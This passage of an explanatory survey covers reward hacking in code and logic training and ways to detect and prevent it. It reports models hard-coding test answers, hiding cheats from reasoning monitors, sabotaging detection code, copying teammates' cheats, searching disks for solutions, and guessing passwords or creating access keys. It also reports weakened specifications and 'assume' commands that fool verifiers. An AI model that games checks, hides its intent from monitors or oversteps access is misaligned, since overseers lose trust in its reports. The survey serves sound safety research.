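*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence that a weak grader can cause cheating. Its tasks involve logic rules instead of ordinary code. A model is given descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and has to write a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A lenient grader checks only that the rule gives the right direction for each listed train. The model can pass by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on, which is equivalent to hard-coding test answers.

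The researchers catch this by renaming the trains and checking the same answer again. A real rule still works, because the cars keep their colors, but a list of train names fails.

GPT-5 and Olmo 3, which were trained with automatically checked rewards, often wrote such lists, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which were not, never did. Because these models differ in many other ways, Helff and colleagues also trained two copies of one model, changing only the grader. The gap between the reward and the score on renamed trains stayed near zero with the strict grader, but with the lenient one it opened midway through training and kept growing.

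Longer reasoning led to more cheating. GPT-5 mini wrote no such lists at its lowest effort setting, 32 at medium and 84 at the highest. Models also cheated more on harder levels, with 40 cheats across all the models on the ten easier levels and 458 on the ten harder ones. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results are compatible because difficulty can make an honest solution less attractive only when one exists. When a task is impossible, making it harder gives the model more real work to finish before a cheat can succeed.

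Hu and colleagues produced the same effect with code. They trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 contest problems, using a grader vulnerable to the three tricks described above. The models had already been trained on synthetic documents about how test software works, but the prompt didn't mention cheating. All four learned to cheat. In a second version, the prompt described the tricks and, in some runs, prohibited them. The prohibition delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it, presumably because the reward still favoured cheating.

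The models' written reasoning did not reliably reveal their cheating. When the prompt hadn't mentioned cheating, the two Qwen models hid or disguised about 30% of their cheats in their reasoning, and the Llama and Gemma models hid or disguised almost all of theirs. Nobody had rewarded them for concealment. However, the researchers had deliberately given the models knowledge of these tricks, so the experiment doesn't show how easily a model would discover them by itself.

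### Wider effects

Cheating can spread beyond the tasks that reward it. While training Mythos 5.1 to operate a computer through its screen, Anthropic found that a few tasks began at a login page without supplying the password. The model could make progress by guessing common passwords, and sometimes by creating new access keys. Anthropic then tested its models on other tasks without this flaw, and all of them tried to guess login details in every attempt. Mythos 5.1 took more extreme steps in about 20% of attempts. Anthropic removed the flawed tasks from later training runs. Its earlier models also guessed passwords, so this training run can't fully explain the behavior.

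*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), another Anthropic study, reports a more worrying result. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to act in harmful ways that the tasks had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the project in 12% of attempts.

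Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat but left much of the bad behaviour in agentic work. Three changes were more effective: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. The third, called inoculation prompting, reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. The researchers think that a model that cheats against instructions learns to associate its own behaviour with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that permission prevents that association. Inoculation prompting doesn't improve the code, so developers who care about correctness still need a grader that catches the cheating.

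Cheating can also pass between agents without further training. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and told them not to cheat. In the main experiments, 7% of agents cheated when working alone, but 94% did so after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one went on to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In Hu and colleagues' study, models saw code from a teammate that had learned to cheat in training. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85% of its submissions and GPT-5.5 in fewer than 1%. Review by the coder or a separate agent reduced the number of cheats delivered, though separate reviewers sometimes rejected genuine solutions.

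### Hiding the tests and sealing the environment

The most direct remedy for hard-coding is to hide the tests from the model. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, this reduced the pass rate on impossible repository tasks to nearly zero, but it also lowered the models' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that drop. This worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, which had mainly cheated by editing tests, but it did not stop models from writing special cases to pass the tests.

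Running a program separately from the grading software prevents the program from forcing a success report. Hu and colleagues checked their trained models with a stricter grader that ran programs this way and compared their outputs as plain text. This grader blocked all three tricks, but the Qwen models still passed some tasks, mainly by hard-coding the test cases. Graders therefore also need test inputs that the model hasn't seen.

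Removing access to old solutions stops a model from retrieving them, but it may still look for them. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models 20 hard tasks from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, in a container with no network access and no later versions of the code. Nearly every model searched for the missing solutions, first in the project's history and then across the rest of the disk. Gui argues that they learned this from training tasks that exposed their solutions, but the study didn't test that explanation. Gui also defines cheating broadly. The most serious category includes listing installed packages and libraries, which an honest programmer might do to understand a build failure.

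### Changing the instructions

Small changes to a prompt can have very large effects. The first four rows below come from Zhong and colleagues, and the last two from Ghosh.

| Change | Model and tasks | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, contest problems with contradictory tests | 92% | 1% |
| Stricter prompt | GPT-5, repository tasks with contradictory tests | 66% | 54% |
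| Option to stop and ask for a human | GPT-5, the same repository tasks | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human | o3, the same repository tasks | 49% | 12% |
| Notice that an AI will review the session | Sonnet 5.5, contest problems with one wrong test | 37% | 13% |
| Instruction not to special-case tests | Sonnet 5.5, the same contest problems | 37% | 2% |

Ghosh's two sentences didn't measurably reduce honest success on the original problems. The option to stop was much less effective for Claude Opus 4.1, and the stricter prompt was far less effective on repository tasks than on contest problems. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.

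Most of these results concern finished models. Hu and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model will gradually stop obeying a prohibition on cheating if the reward favours cheating during training. Similarly, a model given the option to stop would gradually stop using it unless it was also rewarded for reporting impossible tasks.

### Detecting and penalising cheats

Suppose that a detector catches a cheat with probability d, and that a caught cheat receives a penalty of c instead of a reward of 1. If the cheat would otherwise always pass, its expected reward is

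(1 − d) − dc

An honest attempt that passes with probability p, and earns nothing if it fails, has an expected reward of p. Suppose p = 0.1 and the detector catches a cheat with probability d = 0.5. If a detected cheat only loses its reward (penalty c = 0), cheating has an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.1 for an honest attempt. The penalty must be larger than 0.8 for the honest attempt to have the higher expected reward. But detectors don't miss cheats at random. If a detector always misses a certain disguise, cheating that way earns 1 every time, however large the penalty.

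Models do learn to exploit this. Ghosh summarises an earlier OpenAI experiment by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in which a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught 95% of instances of two common cheats, while one that saw only its actions and outputs caught 60%. When the researchers optimised too strongly against the monitor, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions. Vaid cites a more recent study in which penalising only the final actions also led to concealment. Using a detector to find and repair exploitable tasks, as Anthropic did with the login pages, may therefore be safer than building it into the reward.

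How well detectors work depends heavily on the kind of cheat. In Ghosh's study, a language model caught all 55 cheats and flagged only 5 of 202 honest passes, and most of those 5 involved something questionable. Fixed rules applied to the record of each session caught 27 of the 55. *EvilGenie* (2025) similarly found that language models were very good at recognising clear-cut cheating on contest problems, and that hidden tests added little. Zhong and colleagues' monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on repository tasks, where a change affects more code and a plausible excuse is easier to find.

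*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) probably contains the hardest published test of detecting cheats. It has 517 coding sessions, 268 of which include cheats from a list of 54 types. Claude wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the cheats subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when it judged each session separately and 63% when it could compare several at once. The score counts both false alarms and missed cheats. The models tested were the leading ones of January 2026, so current ones may do better.

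Comparing sessions should be easy during training, since the model already makes several attempts at each task. But the comparison worked better when the group included many honest sessions, and a model that has begun to cheat on most attempts produces few. The detectors also had much more trouble with cheats that can be recognized only by understanding the code's purpose than with cheats that show in its form, while the human reviewers did well on both.

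## Expert judgement as a reward

Spotting a subtle cheat, or an honest mistake that the tests don't cover, often requires understanding what the code is for. Experts can bring that understanding, which makes Twiss's proposal to pay them to label AI-written code attractive. An expert can reject program B, the median function that ignores the rule for even-length lists, even if no test covers that rule. But experts are slow, and recent studies suggest that they are also less reliable than one might hope.

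### What experts supply

Experts can give a training system several kinds of data. For the median task, they might look like this:

| Kind of data | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Label | B is wrong | A reward of 0 for B |
| Ranking | A is best, then B, D and C | Teaches a grader which programs experts prefer |
| Correction | B with the even-length rule added | An example to imitate |
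| Written criteria | "Averages the two middle values of an even-length list" | A judge checks each criterion, and the reward depends on how many the program meets |
| Merge decision | The maintainer refuses B | A reward of 0, or a label for a grader to learn from |

An expert's label applies to only one program, which is enough for rejection sampling fine-tuning, where developers collect the programs first and keep the ones that experts approve. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes new programs at every step, so experts would have to keep labelling throughout training. Developers therefore often train a grader to predict the experts' judgements, as in RLHF.

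To learn from rankings, this grader gives each program a score r. A common assumption is that an expert prefers program x to program y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y))))

Training the grader means finding scores that make the experts' actual choices likely. If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that experts will prefer A 88% of the time.

The grader also learns the experts' mistakes. If the experts rarely notice that B ignores the even-length rule, the grader will score B about as highly as A. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a model judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. A policy can learn to exploit the bias but not the noise.

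Corrections are more informative than labels because they show the model what to write instead. They can also train a grader, since the corrected program should score higher than the original. The two versions of B differ only in the even-length rule, so the grader can't use style to tell them apart.

Experts need to write criteria only once per task, and a judge can then apply them to every program the policy writes. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of about 900 instruction-following training tasks, and the reward was the share of criteria an answer satisfied.

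More generally, each criterion has a weight, which is negative for a pitfall. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which the reward is the total weight of the criteria that hold, divided by the sum of the positive weights and limited to between 0 and 1. A program can then make up for failing a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. Suppose correct results for odd-length and even-length lists are worth 3 points each, and four presentation criteria are worth 1 point each. A tidy version of B earns 7 out of 10, while a correct program with poor presentation earns 6. One remedy is to give credit for a group of criteria only if all of them hold. If the two correctness criteria form a single item worth 6 points, B's score falls to 4 and the correct program keeps its 6.

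### What maintainers refuse

Maintainers make an expert judgement whenever they merge or refuse a change. In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a comparison of such decisions with test results. Four active maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The pull requests covered 95 tasks and came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

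METR asked the maintainers to review the changes as they normally would, but to overlook missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a change. The main analysis counts a change as a success only if it passed the benchmark's tests and a maintainer would have merged it.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and approved only 68% of them. METR adjusted for this by dividing the rate at which maintainers would merge each model's changes by 68%. A model with a merge rate of 34%, for example, gets an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models' average success rate was 24.2 percentage points lower when measured by maintainers' decisions than by the tests, compared with 34.9 points before it. METR estimates that maintainers would refuse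 roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass the tests, even after allowing for how often they refuse human ones.

The maintainers gave a main reason for each refusal. The common reasons were that the change didn't resolve the issue or had bugs in its core function, that it broke unrelated code, or that its code quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or didn't follow the project's conventions. Claude Opus 4's changes were approved barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but fewer of them failed the tests and more were refused only for poor code quality. GPT-5 wrote substantially lower-quality code than the Claude models.

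When maintainers reject passing code for broken functionality, that is evidence that the tests accepted wrong code. But they also reject code over style, and a verbose program can still meet its specification on every allowed input, so the 24-point gap doesn't measure how much of the passing code is wrong. Some of the code they approved may also be wrong, because maintainers can miss bugs.

The results for human code are a reason for caution about expert judgement. The maintainers refused about a third of the changes that their own projects had accepted, although they rated 85% of all the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Much of the disagreement was apparently about finishing touches. The sample had only 47 changes, so the true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty.

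Using merge decisions as a reward would penalise some correct code. Suppose a model writes four patches, two of them correct, and the maintainer merges one of the correct patches but refuses the other because of its style. The average reward is 0.25, so the correct patch that was refused gets an advantage of −0.25, the same as the two wrong ones. Developers could avoid this by recording the reason for each refusal and giving correct but untidy code part of the reward.

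METR stresses that its results don't show a fundamental limit on what the models can do. Each agent had one attempt and couldn't revise its work in response to a reviewer's comments, as human developers usually do. The maintainers also lacked the live system that normally runs tests on a proposed change. The study covered part of one benchmark with one agent setup, and newer models might do better. Approval seemed to improve 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but METR considers this only suggestive. The difference shrinks to a statistically insignificant 4.1 points when only the best models of their time are compared.

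Large companies have records of many merge decisions, but these don't always show what an expert thought of the code. In *AutoRefine*, Shahidi, Poon and colleagues (2026) studied changes by an agent at Meta that tries to make software run faster. Most of the changes that Meta's staff abandoned never reached a code reviewer. Of the 57 that were abandoned after a review and had a reason in the comments, only 27 had comments about a problem visible in the change. The others were duplicates, had been replaced by later work, or had been closed for inactivity by a cleanup program.

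### Time, agreement and missed bugs

Careful review takes a long time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed short pieces of code from ChatGPT, taking a median of about 50 minutes per review. The engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro needed about as long for each task.

At that rate, grading the nearly 800,000 programs in the small experiment from the first section would take about 655,000 hours, or roughly 330 years of full-time work. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the grading would cost $33 million, while Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on all the reinforcement learning for its larger model.

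Faster reviews can be almost useless as a reward for correctness. Shahidi and colleagues had two teams of engineers judge 56 AI-written changes from the title, summary and code alone, spending about five minutes on each. Thirty-six of the changes had failed hidden tests. One team recognised three of these as incorrect and the other four. The engineers called the failing changes correct 54% of the time and the passing ones 52.5%. Youden's index is therefore about −0.02, so a reward based on these approvals would have taught a model almost nothing about correctness.

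This test was hard because the engineers couldn't run the code and the researchers had deliberately included 25 failing changes in which a model that knew the outcome could find no fault. But more time and a financial incentive don't guarantee good judgement. Wen and colleagues' students had both and still approved almost half of the wrong programs the trained model wrote.

Reviewers also disagree with each other. The two Meta teams either both judged the change correctly or both failed to on 79% of the tasks, which gives a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement can be much lower for qualities such as readability. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ratings of 124 Java methods by nine students, whose agreement on readability was only 0.23 on a similar scale. In another set of ratings, six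 volunteers scored how well 400 descriptions captured the code changes they described, and all six gave the same score for only 8.5% of the descriptions. There may be no single right answer to such questions for a grader to learn.

### Models that criticise code

A company can try to make its experts more productive by having a model point out possible bugs. OpenAI's CriticGPT (McAleese et al., 2024) was an influential early attempt. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described them. They then rated several critiques of each program, which was easier because they knew at least one real bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a grader to predict these ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the grader scored highly.

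CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. On mistakes ChatGPT had made by itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' weaker results mainly to shorter reviews, but also to gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries. However, CriticGPT reported imaginary bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques found about as many problems as CriticGPT alone, with fewer false alarms.

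CriticGPT also found faults in existing training data. OpenAI ran it on answers, most of them not code, that a contractor had rated as flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, people who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, a second contractor gave answers previously rated as flawless a rating that low 6% of the time.

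McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether better reviews produce a better code model, because it would have been too expensive. They warn that a critic may remove some human biases while adding consistent new ones. If the critic regularly leads reviewers to accept the same mistake, scattered human errors become systematic ones that the code model can learn to exploit during training.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) reports that OpenAI later used a model to review all of its internal pull requests, and that over 80% of developers' reactions were positive. The reviewer did much better when it could see the whole project instead of just the changed lines. Positive reactions are a form of user approval, though. Trębacz also acknowledges the risks that developers will rely on the reviewer too much and that models will learn to game its checks.

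### Model judges

A model judge replaces the expert's verdict altogether. Shahidi and colleagues developed a way to calibrate such a judge with outcomes that a company already records. The judge grades past code changes, and another model examines the wrong verdicts and proposes edits to the judge's instructions. After several rounds, the researchers keep the instructions that work best on a separate set of changes.

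They first tried this on Meta tasks with hidden tests, and let the judge see the fix Meta had used. Calibration raised the share of failing patches the judge caught from 50% to 64%, and the share of good patches it passed from 89% to 95%. The test set had only 13 failing patches, so these figures are rough. When the judge couldn't see Meta's fix, it caught just five of 13 failures in the validation set, even after calibration.

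To find out why, the researchers told a model the outcome of each patch and asked it to explain that outcome from the patch alone. For 12 of the 13 failures, the model declined to give an explanation because the code looked correct. Better instructions can't help a judge that lacks the necessary information. It needs another source of information, such as a reference solution or the ability to run the code.

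Judges can also go out of date. Shahidi and colleagues recalibrated the judge for Meta's performance agent after the agent's workflow changed. The recalibrated judge did much better than the old one on 17 recent changes, but its agreement with the outcomes of 16 older changes was no better than chance. A policy in training also keeps changing, so a judge calibrated at the start may be less accurate by the end.

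Some judges are good at finding bugs but reject too much correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), twelve current models reviewed matched pairs of correct and buggy hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the buggy designs, but they rejected from 2% to 59% of the correct ones. The choice of judge can therefore greatly affect how much correct code earns a reward.

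A strict judge can still provide useful rewards. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) compares a judge with human labels on 292 attempts to combine conflicting edits. The judge accepted no attempt that people had rejected, but it rejected 35% of those they had approved. Training on its verdicts might be slow, but it would rarely reward a wrong program. However, the judge accepted four of five attempts that failed a simple automatic check of the code's structure, so developers should run such checks as well.

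*More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) summarises other research on judges, which found that the same judge can reach different verdicts on repeated runs and that small changes in its instructions can change its verdict. Judges that run code catch different faults from judges that only read it, and the two work best together. One judge that looked for deliberately harmful security patches was right only 55.4% of the time on average.

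Newer models aren't clearly better than older ones at judging less objective qualities. A study by He and colleagues measured how close each human rater came to the median of the other raters, then checked whether model judges came as close. The best judges from earlier studies did worse overall than this human baseline on code summaries, change descriptions and readability. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on those earlier judges.

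A model can write the criteria too. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an "expert agent" explores a project and writes a checklist for each issue. Using these checklists to choose among several patches, without running any tests, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified to 54.2%, at least 3.5 points more than the best alternative in the paper. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) uses model-written criteria as a training reward. Some of these concern how the agent works, such as whether it edits the expected files and stays within a reasonable number of steps. Neither system needs a human expert, so neither provides evidence about the value of expert judgement.

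### What training does to a judge

A judge that agrees well with experts before training may do worse once a policy is trained on its verdicts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, using a judge that checked its answers against written criteria. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and asked three stronger models whether the answers met them. The table shows how often all three disagreed with the judge.

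| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weaker) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (stronger) | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, most of the later gains in reward were therefore probably false. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer of them. In the largest group, 36% of the wrong credits, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when only some of them were met. A code judge could make this mistake with a criterion such as "handles lists of odd and even length", which program B only half meets.

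When Mahmoud and colleagues also asked judges to compare the answers without any criteria, the judges preferred the untrained model's answers, even to those of the model trained with the stronger judge. Training had made the answers more complete, as the criteria required, but less accurate and less concise. Experts who write criteria for code could cause the same problem by listing the features a program should have but omitting what it must not break.

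*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) examines which of a judge's flaws a model learns to exploit. For each kind of empty answer to maths problems, the researchers multiplied how often the model gave it before training by how often the judge wrongly accepted it. In all 12 main training runs that led to exploitation, the model first exploited the kind with the highest product. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one rewarded in its group and so gets a large advantage. The researchers had taught the model to give these empty answers occasionally, so the results don't show how often exploitation would arise in ordinary training.

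### Correcting a cheap reward with audits

Experts can't grade every program, but they can check a random sample of those that earn a reward to estimate how many are wrong, which the reward alone can't be used to estimate. If an expert finds 15 wrong programs in a sample of 100, the share of all rewarded programs that are wrong is probably between 9% and 23%.

In September 2026, Moya and colleagues proposed projected audit correction, a way to use such audits during training. Ordinary training moves the model's parameters in a direction, g, that makes rewarded programs more common. Another direction, h, makes wrong rewarded programs more common. Audits show which rewarded programs are wrong, so the training software can estimate h and move the parameters away from it.

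Simply subtracting h can also make correct programs less common, because both kinds of program depend on the same parameters. The projected correction therefore removes the part of h that points along g:

correction = −λ (h − (g·h / g·g) g)

where λ is the strength of the correction and the dot is the ordinary product of two vectors.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Raising the first makes both correct and wrong rewarded programs more common at a rate of 2. Raising the second makes wrong ones more common and correct ones less common, both at a rate of 1. Then h = (2, 1), the corresponding direction for correct programs is (2, −1), and g is their sum, (4, 0). Subtracting h reduces wrong programs at a rate of 5 but also reduces correct ones at a rate of 3. Subtracting the projected version of h, which is (0, 1), reduces wrong programs at a rate of 1 and increases correct ones at the same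 rate.

This balance holds in general. The correction doesn't change the total growth of rewarded programs at that moment, so anything it takes from the wrong ones goes to the correct ones. But in the example, the reward increases wrong programs at a rate of 8, so they start to become less common only if λ is greater than 8.

Moya and colleagues also prove a limit on q, the share of rewarded programs that are wrong:

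q(t) ≤ q(0) e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

Here t is training time, D is the greatest pressure that the reward exerts towards wrong programs, and κ is a lower bound on how effectively the correction opposes them. The initial share of wrong programs fades, and the reward can sustain a share of at most D/4λκ.

The proof assumes that the grader accepts every correct program, that the audits are always right, and that they cover every wrong program that earns a reward. Reviewers can instead audit a random sample of the rewarded programs. If they audit a quarter of them, each wrong program they find counts four times. The estimate of h is then right on average, but it gets noisier as the sample shrinks.

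They tested the method on a small language model that had to replace six digits with pairs of digits according to a rule. The grader checked only the last pair of the answer. Every prompt contained a hint with the right last pair and a wrong beginning, so the model could earn the reward by copying it. Training lasted for 20 rounds of 16 answers, and these are the average results over five runs:

| Training method | Rewarded answers audited | Answers rewarded | Answers correct |
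|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| Reward alone | none | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Subtracting h | all | 99.7% | 98.4% |
| Projected correction | all | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Subtracting h | a quarter | 99.5% | 96.1% |
| Projected correction | a quarter | 99.5% | 95.2% |

The audits made a large difference. The projection raised accuracy faster but didn't improve the final result. After five rounds with full auditing, 85% of answers were correct with the projected correction and 66% with simple subtraction. With a quarter of the rewarded answers audited, a run needed only 72 audits on average.

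Nobody has yet tried this on code. Auditing even a quarter of the rewarded programs would be far too expensive for many training runs. If half of the nearly 800,000 programs in the earlier example earned a reward, experts would have to review about 98,000 of them. Moya and colleagues didn't test lower audit rates with the language model.

The audits in this experiment came from software that had the right answer, whereas human reviewers make mistakes. If they overlook a wrong program, the correction does not discourage it. If they mark correct code as wrong because they dislike its style, the correction trains the model to write less of it.

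## Machine-checked proof as a reward

In formal verification, software checks a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification on every allowed input, whereas tests try only a sample of inputs. The software can do this for every program the policy writes, while experts can audit only a sample. But somebody first has to write the specification in logic, and the check doesn't show whether the specification describes what the user wanted.

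### Proving a median function

The median task looks like this in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```dafny
method Median(xs: seq<real>) returns (m: real)
  requires |xs| > 0
  ensures |xs| % 2 == 1 ==> m == Sorted(xs)[|xs| / 2]
  ensures |xs| % 2 == 0 ==>
    m == (Sorted(xs)[|xs| / 2 - 1] + Sorted(xs)[|xs| / 2]) / 2.0
```

The `requires` line is a precondition that limits inputs to non-empty lists. The `ensures` lines are postconditions that the result m must satisfy. The arrow means "if … then", |xs| is the length of the list, and Sorted(xs) is the list in ascending order. The full specification would also define Sorted in logic.

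Dafny checks a program without running it. It turns the program and specification into proof obligations, logical statements that must all hold, and passes them to a solver that tries to prove them. Program B returns the item at position |xs| / 2 of the sorted list whatever the length, so it meets the first postcondition. The second requires that item to equal the average of the two middle items in every list of even length, which is possible only if the two middle items are always equal. In [1, 3, 2, 5] they are 2 and 3, so Dafny rejects B however many odd-length lists it handles correctly.

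Dafny can also reject a correct program, because the solver often needs the programmer to supply a loop invariant, a fact that holds before and after every pass of a loop. If program A sorts the list with a loop of its own, the invariant could be "the first i items are in ascending order, and the list still contains its original items". Dafny checks that the invariant holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies the required result when the loop ends. These checks cover any number of passes, which is necessary because the number depends on the input.

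Verus, a verifier for the Rust language, works in much the same way. In Lean, the proof is a sequence of commands that guide the prover (*AlgoVeri*, 2026). Many current models can write such proofs, and Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if they sometimes write nonsense, because the checker will reject it. However, Lean has had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false statement, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-generated Lean code.

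### From a verdict to a reward

The simplest reward is 1 if the checker accepts the program and 0 if it doesn't. If the checker is sound and the specification is right, all rewarded code is correct. The problem is false negatives, because a correct program gets a reward of 0 if its proof is incomplete.

An early system, *AlphaVerus* (2024), had a model translate programs into Verus and reused the successful translations as examples for later attempts. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) went further and trained a 3-billion-parameter model on its own verified programs. They started from 274 specifications and had another model propose new ones, aiming for a range of difficulties. The model being trained tried each specification ten times, and they fine-tuned it on the programs that Verus accepted. They chose this over reinforcement learning because reinforcement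 learning would penalise correct programs that Verus couldn't confirm.

On 78 problems adapted from MBPP, the trained model succeeded in 25.3% of single attempts. A copy trained only on the original specifications reached 11.0%, and prompting with AlphaVerus's method reached 6.5%. When Wilf and colleagues also trained on programs that Verus had rejected, the score fell to 11.3%, so the extra problems barely helped without the checker.

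A pass-or-fail reward provides no signal when every attempt at a task fails, which often happens when a model must write both code and proof. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, solve this by giving credit for each proof obligation that the program meets. They sort the obligations into categories, such as postconditions and array bounds, and calculate

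Ω = (sum of w × r over the categories) / (sum of w over the categories)

where r is the share of a category's obligations that the program meets and w is the category's weight. They fix the list of obligations in advance, so a model can't raise its score by giving itself easier ones. A fully verified program earns another 2 points.

If the two postconditions were the only obligations in the median task, program A would earn 3 and B would earn 0.5. Suppose a group contains A, B and six programs that earn 0. The average reward is 0.44, so A's advantage is +2.56 and B's is +0.06 (before dividing by the standard deviation). Training slightly favours B even though the checker has rejected it. If one of the six were also correct, B's advantage would be −0.31. Partial credit for proofs can therefore reinforce wrong programs, as partial credit for tests can, but the large bonus limits this to groups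 with few correct programs.

A model can also cheat by adding the precondition that the list has odd length, which lets program B pass, or by inserting an `assume` command, which makes Dafny accept a statement without proof. Ma and colleagues compare the submitted specification with the original and search for such commands. A partial proof without cheating scores between 0 and 1, a changed specification between −1 and 0, and an unproved assumption −2 or less.

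The table shows the percentage of new tasks solved by a 35-billion-parameter model trained on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. It gives separate results for tasks where the model had to supply only the missing annotations, such as loop invariants, and tasks where it had to write both the code and the proof.

| Training | Annotations only | Code and proof |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 66.1 |
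| Imitating reference proofs | 60.9 | 53.2 |
| Reward for full verification only | 75.2 | 71.0 |
| Graded reward | 76.7 | 93.5 |

The graded reward made little difference to annotations but a large difference to complete programs. A copy of the model trained only to write proofs also helped with complete programs, and without it the score was 88.7%. The researchers picked the best version from each training run using the same tasks as the final score, so the results for all the trained models are probably slightly too high. Some of the skill carried over to Verus, which wasn't part of the training. On a set of short functions, the share of verified programs rose from 17.2% to 36.6%.

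### When the model writes the specification

Ma and colleagues gave the model a specification and penalised any change to it. If the model writes its own specification, the easiest way to earn the reward is to write one that requires very little of the code.

Suppose the median function's only postcondition is `m in xs`, meaning that the result must be an item of the list. A program that returns the first item passes, and so does program B. Program A fails, because the correct median of [1, 3, 2, 5] is 2.5, which isn't in the list. The checker is working correctly, but the two wrong programs get a higher reward than the correct one.

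Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, observed this kind of failure in training. Their models received Dafny code and had to write its specification and annotations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written reference specifications for about 20,000 functions. The researchers fine-tuned on 3,000 of these, used another 4,500 for reinforcement learning, and tested the models on 512 more. One reward depended on whether the code compiled and passed the verifier. Another added credit for a specification at least as strong as the reference, which means that

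- it allows every input that the reference allows, and
- for those inputs, its postconditions imply the reference's postconditions.

Dafny can check both conditions. A median specification limited to odd-length lists would fail the first, and `m in xs` would fail the second.

| Model | Training | Passed the verifier | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Fine-tuning only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
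| 0.5 billion | Verifier reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Strength reward added | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Fine-tuning only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Strength reward added | 85.9% | 55.3% |

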